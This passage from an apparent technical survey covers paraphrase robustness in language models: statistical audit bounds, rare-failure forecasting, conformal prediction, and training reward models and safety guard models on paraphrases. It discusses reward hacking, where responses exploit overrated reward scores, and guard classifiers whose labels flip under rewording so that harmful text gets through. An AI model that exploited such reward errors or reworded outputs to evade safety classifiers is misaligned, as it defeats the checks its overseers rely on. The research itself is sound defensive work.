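Suppose each paraphrase drawn from the generator makes the model fail with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent draws produce no failure is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.001$ and ten draws this is 0.99, so the test finds a failure only about 1% of the time. A tester needs 693 draws for an even chance of finding one, and 2,995 for a 95% chance. A failure this rare still matters if many people ask the same question. If a million people ask it, and their wordings follow the generator's distribution, about 1,000 get a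 wrong answer.

The worst score in a sample is therefore an optimistic estimate of the true worst case. After ten independent draws from a generator, the next draw has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below all of them (ignoring ties), since any of the eleven is equally likely to be the lowest. So on average, about 9% of the generator's paraphrases score below the worst of ten. A worst-of-eleven score like RobustAlpacaEval's roughly marks where the worst tenth of phrasings begins, and the worst phrasing may score far lower.

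### A search followed by a test

ER-AUDIT is the procedure that Wang and colleagues, mentioned at the start of the report, use to check whether further training has made a model less reliable. It compares the model before and after the training on questions that the training didn't cover. For each paraphrase $q$ of such a question, the auditor calculates

$$\Delta(q) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{right answer}) - P_{\text{after}}(\text{right answer})}{\max\{\kappa,\ \text{gain on the training task}\}}$$

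where $\kappa$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.80 to 0.65 on a paraphrase, while training raised it from 0.5 to 0.8 on a related question from the training task, $\Delta$ is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. The paraphrase passes if $\Delta$ is no higher than a chosen threshold. A pass doesn't mean that the answer is right, because a model that was equally wrong before and after training also passes. The statistics work the same way for any other pass mark, including a correct answer.

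The audit has two stages:

1. **Search.** A generator writes a list of varied paraphrases. If any of them fails, the auditor reports it and stops.
2. **Test.** If none fails, the auditor draws new paraphrases independently and works out a lower bound on the pass probability $\pi$, which is one minus the failure probability.

The bound follows from a short argument. Independent draws pass $t$ times in a row with probability $\pi^t$. The auditor picks an acceptable error rate $\eta$, such as 0.05. If $\pi$ were below $\eta^{1/t}$, the chance of $t$ straight passes would be below $\eta$. After $t$ passes and no failure, the auditor can therefore state with confidence $1-\eta$ that

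$$\pi \ge \eta^{1/t}$$

A single failure sets the bound to zero. To reach a target pass probability $\tau$, the auditor needs at least $\ln \eta / \ln \tau$ passes, rounded up:

| Pass probability to guarantee | Passes needed, 95% confidence | Passes needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Ten passes with no failures support a lower bound of only 0.74 on the pass probability at 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 50% more draws, while cutting the upper bound on the failure probability to a tenth takes ten times as many.

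### Fresh samples and early stopping

The auditor can't count the search paraphrases towards the test. The bound requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the search prompts the generator for batches of paraphrases that differ from one another.

Reusing the search draws would cause trouble even if they were independent. Suppose 1,000 models each have a pass probability of 0.95, and an auditor searches 100 paraphrases for each. About six models pass all 100 by luck. If the auditor reused those passes, all six would get a lower bound of 0.970, which is above their true pass probability. Six errors in 1,000 audits is well within the 5% allowance, but every bound would be wrong among the models that passed the search. With 100 fresh draws, each of the six has a 99.4% chance of failing at least once.

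The auditor may, however, look at the bound after every draw and stop at any time. This would invalidate many ordinary tests, because each look adds another chance of a misleading result, but it does no harm here. For a model with a pass probability of 0.95, the bound is 0.9497 after 58 passes, which is correct, and 0.9505 after 59, which is slightly too high. The bound can be too high at 59 draws or later only if the first 59 all passed, and the probability of that is 4.8%, however many more draws or looks follow.

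Wang and colleagues prove the general case by imagining a gambler who starts with one unit and stakes everything on each paraphrase passing. A pass multiplies the money by $1/\tau$ and a failure loses it all. If the true pass probability is $\tau$ or less, the odds don't favour the gambler, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $1/\eta$ units to at most $\eta$. Reaching that amount is therefore good evidence that the pass probability is above $\tau$.

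*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses bets of this kind to control the error rate when the auditor chooses what to test next based on earlier results. This might let an auditor combine the search and the test, which ER-AUDIT keeps separate.

### Other generators and other users

The bound covers only the generator that wrote the samples. If there are several generators, the auditor tests each one and reports the lowest bound, $L$. Each test can use the same error rate, $\eta$, as a single test, although making several claims at once usually requires a stricter one. This is because $L$ can exceed the lowest pass probability only if the bound for the generator with that probability is too high, which has probability at most $\eta$. With 100 passes from each of two generators, $L$ is 0.970, and it also holds for any mixture of the two. Pooling all 200 passes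 would give a higher bound, 0.985, but only for an even mixture.

Users don't write like either generator, so Wang and colleagues also give a result for other distributions. It uses the total variation distance $r$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of sentences. One such set is the paraphrases that pass. If the generators give it a probability of at least $L$, a distribution at distance $r$ from them, or from a mixture of them, gives it at least

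$$\max\{0,\ L - r\}$$

Suppose 80% of users word a question the way the generators do, and 20% use slang that the generators never produce. Then $r$ is 0.2 and the bound falls from 0.970 to 0.770.

An adversary who always sends the same phrasing is much further away, at a distance of $1-q$ if the generator writes that phrasing with probability $q$. If the generator writes it once in a thousand draws, $r$ is 0.999 and the bound is zero. With $L$ at 0.970, the bound is above zero only if $q$ is above 3%, and then the 100 test draws had at least a 95% chance of including the phrasing. The guarantee against a deliberate adversary therefore adds nothing to having tested that phrasing.

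The audit doesn't estimate $r$, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to do in practice. Two batches of 100 long paraphrases may have no sentence in common even when they come from the same generator, so comparing samples directly gives little information about the distance. The theorems also assume that every sample is a valid paraphrase. In *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), this was true of 96%, 78% or 62% of 50 sampled questions, depending on the generator.

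### What the audit found

Wang and colleagues audited three models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, comparing versions trained on honest debates with versions trained on debates that contained misleading arguments. The test used 222 questions about stories and 101 about science, each with two answer options. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote 100 paraphrases per question for the search. For the test, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote up to 100 more.

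For the largest model, the search found a failing paraphrase for 90 of the story questions after honest training and 103 after misleading training. On the science questions, the counts were 35 and 40. Either gap could easily be due to chance, but the misleading version had more failures for all three models on both sets of questions. On the story questions, it also had higher average accuracy for all three models, so an ordinary accuracy test would have ranked it above the honest version.

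Wang and colleagues report the average lower bound over all questions. When the auditor uses all 100 draws per generator, the bound for a question at 95% confidence is 0.970 if no draw fails and zero otherwise. The average is therefore 0.970 times the share of questions with no failure. An average of 0.5 means that about 52% of questions had no failure, not that half the paraphrases of a typical question pass.

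The 95% confidence also applies to each question separately, so as many as 11 of the 222 bounds could be expected to be false. To be 95% confident that all the bounds are right, the auditor could divide $\eta$ by 222, which lowers the bound for 100 passes from 0.970 to 0.919.

A stronger guarantee would take much longer to compute. The test took 42 seconds per question for the 20-billion-parameter model on one high-end chip. At that rate, 2,995 paraphrases from each generator would take about 21 minutes per question, or more than three days for the 222 story questions, plus the time needed to write the paraphrases.

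### When a few paraphrases fail

A bound that drops to zero at the first failure suits an audit in which any failure is worth reporting. It is a poor description of a model that passes 298 times out of 299. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934, allows for failures. After $x$ failures in $n$ draws, its upper limit $\bar p$ on the failure probability solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k}\, \bar p^{\,k} (1-\bar p)^{n-k} = \eta$$

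The left side is the chance of seeing $x$ or fewer failures if the true failure probability is $\bar p$. With no failures, the equation reduces to $(1-\bar p)^n = \eta$, which is the ER-AUDIT bound. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports that one failure in 299 runs lowers the guaranteed pass probability from 0.990 to 0.984, and that guaranteeing 0.99 despite one failure takes 473 runs. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance, because the interval's guarantee can fail if the tester decides when to stop based on the results.

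The method applies to any distribution of prompts that a tester can sample from. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, has the tester specify the distribution first and then draws prompts from it independently. Because the distribution is specified, readers at least know which inputs the guarantee covers.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, point out that the interval is weak when failures are rare. They kept the prompt fixed and studied the randomness in the model's answers. In one test of the model Phi-4, a budget of 1,000 generated tokens (words or pieces of words) was enough for about a dozen answers. None was harmful, and the interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from zero to 0.264. The lower end stays at zero until a failure turns up, however many samples are drawn.

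Their alternative is to explore the tree of possible answers word by word, follow the branches that seem likely to turn harmful, and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, so it is a lower bound that holds with certainty. For Phi-4 at the highest randomness setting, the bound was about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. The upper limit was roughly a quarter, so the two bounds barely narrow down the true probability.

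The idea could carry over to paraphrases if the generator's word probabilities are available. A tester could add up the probabilities of all known failing paraphrases to get a guaranteed lower bound on the failure probability. This bound could show that a model is unreliable, but never that it is reliable. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

### Typos and changes of layout

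Other guarantees try to predict the effect of random changes from a model's internal calculations. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, do this for changes that should make no difference to a reader, such as typos, invisible characters and a different prompt layout. They start from the margin $\rho$, the distance between the model's internal vector for an input and the boundary at which its answer would change. Random changes shift the margin by an average amount $\mu$, which is negative if they tend to hurt. The answer stays right for at least a share $1-\varphi$ of the random changes if

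$$\rho > -\mu + \xi$$

where $\xi$ is an allowance for how much the shift varies. A simple correction, which predicts the average shift and subtracts it, makes more inputs meet this condition. The table shows the share of examples certified to stay right under at least 90% of random changes:

| Model | Layout, before correction | Layout, after | Typos and similar, before | Typos and similar, after |
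|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

The correction lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts by an average of 1% to 16%, depending on the model and the type of change.

The theorem assumes that the changes don't concentrate in small volumes of the vector space. A finite collection of texts has no volume, so this assumption can hold only approximately for text. The approximation seems decent for typos and layouts, since the models classified altered versions of certified examples correctly almost every time. It is unknown whether it would work for paraphrases.

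Sampling is simpler for a single input. By the ER-AUDIT formula, 29 passes in a row give the same 90% guarantee at 95% confidence, with no assumption about vectors. The margin method is more useful for untested inputs, but its guarantees for them were weaker. After the correction, Zhou and colleagues could guarantee only 5% to 43% for new examples from the same source.

### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose we score 99 calibration questions by how badly the right answer to each fits the model's predictions. If a new question comes from the same source, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. A set that includes every answer scoring at or below the 90th-lowest calibration score therefore contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

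Rewording only the new questions breaks this symmetry. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, try to restore it by averaging the score over several paraphrases of each question. They prove that this works if paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same distribution of sentences as paraphrasing the original. Real generators are unlikely to meet this condition exactly. Repeated back-translation, for instance, can keep losing facts with each round. Xin and colleagues also show that when the condition fails, a total variation distance limits the loss of coverage, much as one does in ER-AUDIT.

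They tested the method on Qwen3-8B with a target of 90% and six answer options per question. The comparison method averages the model's own probabilities over paraphrases. The table gives the share of questions whose set contained the right answer when the calibration questions kept their original wording:

| Benchmark | Model's probabilities, original questions | Model's probabilities, reworded | New score, original questions | New score, reworded |
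|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.4% | 84.8% | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| CosmosQA | 91.3% | 87.9% | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| HellaSwag | 89.9% | 87.3% | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| HaluDial | 90.9% | 86.2% | 92.7% | 95.9% |
| HaluSum | 89.8% | 88.2% | 95.1% | 94.2% |

Averaging over paraphrases was not enough by itself, since the comparison method does that too and missed the target on every reworded benchmark. The new score also uses a small network trained on the model's internal vectors, which accounts for most of the improvement in set size. This network cut the average set from 2.89 answers to 1.37 without any paraphrases in its training. In a version that did train on paraphrases, averaging over six wordings reduced the set only from 1.36 answers to 1.33. Averaging helped more with stability, as the average number of answers that entered or left the set when a question was reworded fell from 0.203 to 0.171.

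The 90% is an average over questions and wordings together. A system could meet it while missing the answer to one question in ten under every wording, or while missing the answer under one wording in ten for every question. Conformal prediction doesn't distinguish these cases, though they are very different results for a robustness test.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A hundred passes cannot show whether a failure probability is one in a thousand or one in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same number of queries by estimating, for each query, the probability $p$ that the model's output shows some unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only pass or fail. A query that has never produced the behaviour may still have a $p$ of 0.001 or 0.01, and the highest values in the sample show how quickly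 the risk grows with the number of queries.

They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and assume that for high scores the share of queries above $\psi$ follows

$$\ln(\text{share above } \psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose one query in 100 scores above −2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.06%, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, which corresponds to 1.1%. Each further tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast probability is 6.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 19% for the worst in 100,000.

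Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on queries from a fixed generator, a language model that repeatedly answered the same prompt, rather than on paraphrases. Using 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous information, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

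These forecasts depend on assumptions that a sample can't fully check. Future queries must come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and the tail must follow a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the method, also allows tails of other shapes. The line is fitted to only ten points, so the result varies with the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test changes in the distribution or adversaries who adapt their queries to the model.

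Another approach divides a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If one draw in ten reaches some level of risk, and one in ten of those reaches the next, four such steps give a probability of one in 10,000, and no single step requires thousands of draws. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes such a method. It also finds that methods which treat a model's uncorrelated internal features as independent tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, which would lead to false alarms.

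Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) come closest to paraphrase testing in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every version. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change this probability by several orders of magnitude. To measure very small probabilities, they sampled answers from a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weighted each answer to correct for the alteration. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model.

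Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of rewordings with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new ones exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of rewordings exceed the threshold, 100 new ones will include at least one such rewording 63% of the time. The predictions matched the held-out rewordings well. However, the random split seems to have put wordings of the same request on both sides, so the test is better evidence that the method can predict risk for new wordings than for new requests. The formula also assumes that the $n$ rewordings are independent draws from one distribution, which is not true if an attacker finds a high-risk wording and sends it again.

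## Training reward models and safety classifiers on paraphrases

Developers who find failures on sampled paraphrases usually want to fix them through training. Robust optimisation would require training on the worst paraphrase in the ideal set, but nobody can find that paraphrase, so researchers train on something they can compute from a sample.

### Three substitutes for the worst case

Suppose a generator has written $k$ paraphrases, $x_1$ to $x_k$, of an input $x_0$ whose right answer is $y$. The simplest option is to add them to the training data, which minimises the average loss:

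$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k} L(\theta, x_i, y)\right]$$

Retraining on SCPN's paraphrases or on the outputs of replacement rules works this way. A second option keeps the ordinary loss on the original and penalises differences between the model's scores $f$ for the original and for its paraphrases:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x_0, y) + \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(f(x_i) - f(x_0)\big)^2\right]$$

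The number $\alpha$ sets how much agreement matters. The penalty doesn't involve $y$, so it also works on unlabelled text. But a model can reduce the penalty to zero by giving every input the same score.

The third option trains on the worst sampled paraphrase:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{0 \le i \le k} L(\theta, x_i, y)\right]$$

This is the original min-max objective with the sampled paraphrases as the uncertainty set. Training on the worst point in an embedding region has the same form, but its uncertainty set is a box of vectors.

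The losses were 0.1 for the sentence about the child and 0.1, 0.2 and 2.3 for its three rewordings. The first objective uses the average of all four, 0.675. The second uses the original's loss, 0.1, plus a penalty that comes almost entirely from the last rewording. The third uses the largest loss, 2.3.

False paraphrases, rewordings that change the right answer, affect all three objectives. The first gives a false paraphrase only a share of the weight. The second pushes the model to give the same score to two sentences that deserve different ones. The third tends to select the false paraphrase for training, because a good model will have a high loss on the old label.

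### Reward models and reworded answers

A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use the scores to train chatbots or to choose the best of several responses. Both uses favour responses that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. Suppose 64 responses are equally good, but their wording shifts their scores at random with a standard deviation of one point. The response with the highest score will be overrated by about 2.3 points on average.

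*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on altered versions of RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. A reward model is right if it scores the better response higher. The paper used 28 kinds of change that should not affect this ranking, including typos, extra quotation marks and different answer layouts.

Two of the 28 produce paraphrases. For one, Llama-3-70B rewrote the prompt and both responses, for example turning "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". For the other, a translation system translated the text into Spanish and back five times, and the researchers resampled if the result's embedding similarity to the original was below 0.7.

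All the reward models lost accuracy. Among the seven standard models, which output a score, the most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues then trained their own reward model on conversations with human ratings. Llama-3-70B paraphrased each response $y$ into $\tilde y$, and the model $R$ minimised

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

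where $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha$ is 10. For comparison, they trained another model with the paraphrases as extra data, so that its loss was $(R(x,y)-s)^2 + (R(x,\tilde y)-s)^2$. The two losses are more alike than they look. If $\bar R$ is the average of the two scores, the second loss equals

$$2\big(\bar R - s\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Adding paraphrases to the data therefore already penalises disagreement, but with a quarter of the weight it gives to accuracy. The regularised loss weights disagreement ten times as heavily as accuracy, so the experiment largely tests how much weight agreement should get.

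| Subset | Training | Original accuracy | Accuracy after changes | Drop, all changes | Drop, paraphrases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat | Paraphrases as data | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 | 3.1 |
| Chat | Regularised | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Chat Hard | Paraphrases as data | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 | 6.8 |
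| Chat Hard | Regularised | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Safety | Paraphrases as data | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Safety | Regularised | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | Paraphrases as data | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | Regularised | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 | 5.5 |

Regularisation roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to altered inputs on Chat Hard, where the two responses differ in subtle ways. But a little over half of that improvement came from accuracy on the originals falling, from 70.6% to 66.4%. On Safety, the drop shrank only because accuracy on the originals fell, and accuracy on the altered inputs fell too, from 75.3% to 73.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training conversations contained no explicit safety examples.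 On Chat and Reasoning, regularisation did improve accuracy on the altered inputs, by 4.3 and 3.2 points.

Surprisingly, training the regularised model on paraphrases barely changed its drop in accuracy on paraphrased Chat Hard pairs. Subtracting each model's drop from its original accuracy suggests that the regularised model ranked about 60% of the paraphrased pairs correctly and the standard model about 64%. One possible reason is that paraphrasing a subtly worse response can remove the flaw that made it worse. The researchers made only small-scale manual checks of the paraphrases, so this is hard to rule out.

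The test paraphrases came from the same model and instructions as the training paraphrases. The back-translations through Spanish came from a generator not seen in training, but the comparison of the three training methods pools them with typos, code edits and all the other changes. The comparison is good evidence that the training carries over to other kinds of change, but it provides little evidence about other paraphrasers.

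Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses from a chatbot, or to supply such selections as training data for the chatbot. Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, preferred the results from the regularised model in up to 59% of cases. The gain is modest, but it matters more than the benchmark result because the purpose of reward models is to select responses.

### A missing comparison in robotics

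A similar penalty seems to have worked much better on robot videos. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction from 1 to 5. They counted a contradiction when one wording of the instruction got a 1 or 2 and another wording got a 4 or 5 for the same video. Their training loss adds the variance of the scores over a set of paraphrases:

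$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_{k}\big[R(\tau, g_k)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the video and $g_k$ is one wording of the goal. Training cut Qwen3-VL-4B's contradictions from 20.0% of videos to 5.7% for rewordings that turn an action into a description of the finished state, or the reverse. The model's average error fell from 1.02 points to 0.37.

However, the starting model had no special training in scoring robots. RoboReward-4B, which another group had trained for this job, gave contradictory scores on 8.6% of the same videos and had an average error of 0.46. When the rewordings only swapped synonyms, its contradiction rate was 3.4%, slightly better than the 4.2% of the model trained with the variance penalty. Ordinary training on robot scores might therefore account for most of the improvement. Testing a version of Qwen3-VL-4B trained on the same videos without the penalty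 would show whether it does.

### Teaching the model what should change its score

A consistency penalty trains a reward model to ignore changes in wording, but it doesn't train the model to recognize differences in quality. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to do both with a method called Crome. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash identify the qualities that matter for a response, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite responses to be better or worse in one of them. Each rewrite is paired with its original for training, and it is known which of the two is better.

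Crome also needs pairs that should tie. It takes two responses and attaches them to an unrelated question, so that both are equally irrelevant however they are written. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference into a probability of winning, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is smallest when $\Delta$ is zero and grows in both directions.

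Wu's group had not released reWordBench, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it, using GPT-4o to write the paraphrases. Crome reached 72.7% on the altered inputs, compared with 60.0% for standard training and 64.7% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8%, so Crome avoided the trade-off in the earlier experiment.

The main version of Crome trains on no paraphrases, so every paraphraser in the test is unseen. Srivastava and colleagues also tried using paraphrases as the tied pairs, which worked better than having no ties, but other kinds of tie did best on both benchmarks. They point out that a rewrite meant to change only the style can change the content too.

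The gains depend on the model that writes the pairs. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini, Crome's accuracy on the altered inputs was 67.9%, and its lead over RRM shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2.

Crome also reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. When choosing among answers to harmful requests, the standard reward model selected a harmful one 32.8% of the time with two candidates and 42.1% of the time with 32 candidates. Crome's rate rose from 32.2% to 39.4% over the same range.

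### Guard models and the problem of a target

A guard model reads a chatbot's response and estimates the probability that it is safe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found that one guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the model would block the second refusal.

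They trained six guard models to be more consistent, without any human labels. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote paraphrases of each response and then judged which ones kept the meaning. Training pulled the $n$ scores in each set, $p_1$ to $p_n$, towards a shared target $\hat p$:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|$$

The choice of target is critical because the target is the only part of the loss that indicates whether the response is safe. Training towards the average score, the obvious choice, tended to raise all the scores because guard models rated most of these responses as safe. Some models stopped rating anything as confidently unsafe. Their labels rarely flipped because they labelled nearly everything safe, and their accuracy fell on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels.

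Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target from the shape of the scores:

1. Convert each score to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
2. Measure the skew from the quartiles, which a single extreme score can't affect much.
3. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, aim for the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, aim for the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, aim for the 40th.

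If the scores are 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95, their average is 0.55, which would teach the model that the response is safe even though three of the five are below 0.5. Because the scores are skewed upwards, the new rule picks 0.30 instead.

The rule is less cautious than this example suggests. If a guard model wrongly rates most paraphrases of a harmful response as safe and catches only a few, the 75th percentile teaches it to miss those too. The best evidence that this doesn't happen too often is that accuracy mostly rose:

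| Guard model | Average flip rate before | After | BeaverTails accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.53% | 24.66% | 72.49% | 74.54% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.91% | 18.18% | 68.72% | 72.03% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.87% | 9.14% | 80.77% | 82.89% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.36% | 15.21% | 79.94% | 79.81% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.82% | 15.65% | 47.73% | 49.06% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 34.99% | 6.54% | 47.96% | 49.12% |

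Accuracy rises by 1.6 points on average. ShieldGemma was right less than half the time on a two-way choice both before and after training on paraphrases, so making it more consistent is of little use.

### What the flip rates measure

The 44.53% for LLaMA Guard 8B is the average of three shares, not the share of all responses whose label flipped. Pinneri and Louizos sorted responses into three bins by their original score and found the share in each bin for which at least one paraphrase flipped the label. The shares were 50.00% for confidently unsafe responses, 83.33% for ambiguous ones and 0.25% for confidently safe ones.

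The bins probably have very different sizes. A rate of 0.25% requires about 400 responses, while 5 out of 6 would give 83.33%. If the bins held 2, 6 and 400 responses, only seven of the 408 labels would have flipped, or 1.7%.

Training also moves responses between bins, which can change a bin's flip rate even when no flips are created or removed. When Pinneri and Louizos applied temperature scaling, the flip rate in ShieldGemma's ambiguous bin fell from 50% to 3%, presumably because many stable responses had moved into it. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's log-odds by the same number, so it can't move any score across 0.5 and therefore can't create or remove flips. A fall from 44.53% to 24.66% might therefore reflect fewer flips, a reshuffling of the bins or both.

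The quality of the paraphrases is another concern. Of the pairs that the Qwen judge accepted from a standard set of sentence pairs, people judged only 64% to be close in meaning. With the same error rates, the figure would be about 96% on a set where four in five pairs were good. Even so, some bad pairs got through. One paraphrase set treats "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as equivalent. The original guard model scored them 0.21 and 0.90, and training lowered the second score to 0.44. Someone might say the first about immigrants and the second about a server room, so there was some reason to score them differently.

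To test for generalisation, the researchers had the responses reworded in four styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate. They conclude that the gains carry over. The flip rates before and after training are more mixed:

| Guard model | Unsafe bin | Ambiguous bin | Safe bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 58.33% → 37.04% | 84.21% → 74.58% | 6.47% → 10.04% |
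| LLaMA Guard 1B | 84.85% → 27.27% | 91.30% → 82.26% | 13.26% → 17.04% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.00% → 16.67% | 68.94% → 72.03% | 18.90% → 26.85% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.27% → 16.67% | 88.08% → 78.39% | 49.44% → 30.29% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.31% → 18.18% | 84.44% → 55.96% | 9.69% → 3.97% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.55% → 25.00% | 90.70% → 56.34% | 11.52% → 10.18% |

Four of the 18 rates rose, and three of those were in the safe bin, which probably holds most of the responses. For Granite Guardian 8B, the only rate that fell went from 20.00% to 16.67%, which could be a change from one flip in five responses to one in six. In support of the claim, the unsafe-bin rate fell for all six models, and flips in that bin let harmful text through.

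The test paraphrases use new styles, but the same small model appears to have written them, so they test generalization to new instructions but not to a new paraphraser. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that stylistic habits may leak from the training set into the test set.

### Multiple-choice questions

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered inconsistently across paraphrases. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question. Llama then answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama answered correctly in all eight orders for one or two of the three versions, but not for all three.

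In training, a model saw a question with a paraphrase, and learned to restate the question and check that its answer still held before committing to it. This is closest to adding paraphrases to the data. Choi measures consistency by taking the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over the three versions of each question, averaging it over all questions and converting it to a logarithmic score:

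$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2(\text{average standard deviation})$$

On general knowledge, Llama's score rose from 2.186 to 2.629. The next table converts the scores back into standard deviations, in percentage points:

| Model | Subject | Spread before | Spread after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 22.0 | 16.2 | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 26.4 | 20.1 | 73.8% | 68.5% |
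| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 15.8 | 13.8 | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 15.1 | 16.3 | 34.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 13.9 | 13.2 | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 4.5 | 3.5 | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Llama improved the most, but Choi picked the questions because the original Llama was inconsistent on them, so almost any change to Llama would make it look more consistent. The other two models, which were not used to select the questions, improved by two points or less, and Mistral became less consistent at mathematics. Before training, Mistral looked much more consistent at mathematics than Llama, though it answered correctly less than half as often.

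In RoParQ, the trained models received a prompt that told them to paraphrase the question before answering, while the original models received an ordinary one. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from the prompt rather than the training. The same two paraphrasers also wrote both the training and test questions, so RoParQ doesn't test the trained models on paraphrases from an unseen paraphraser.

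### Training on harder rewordings

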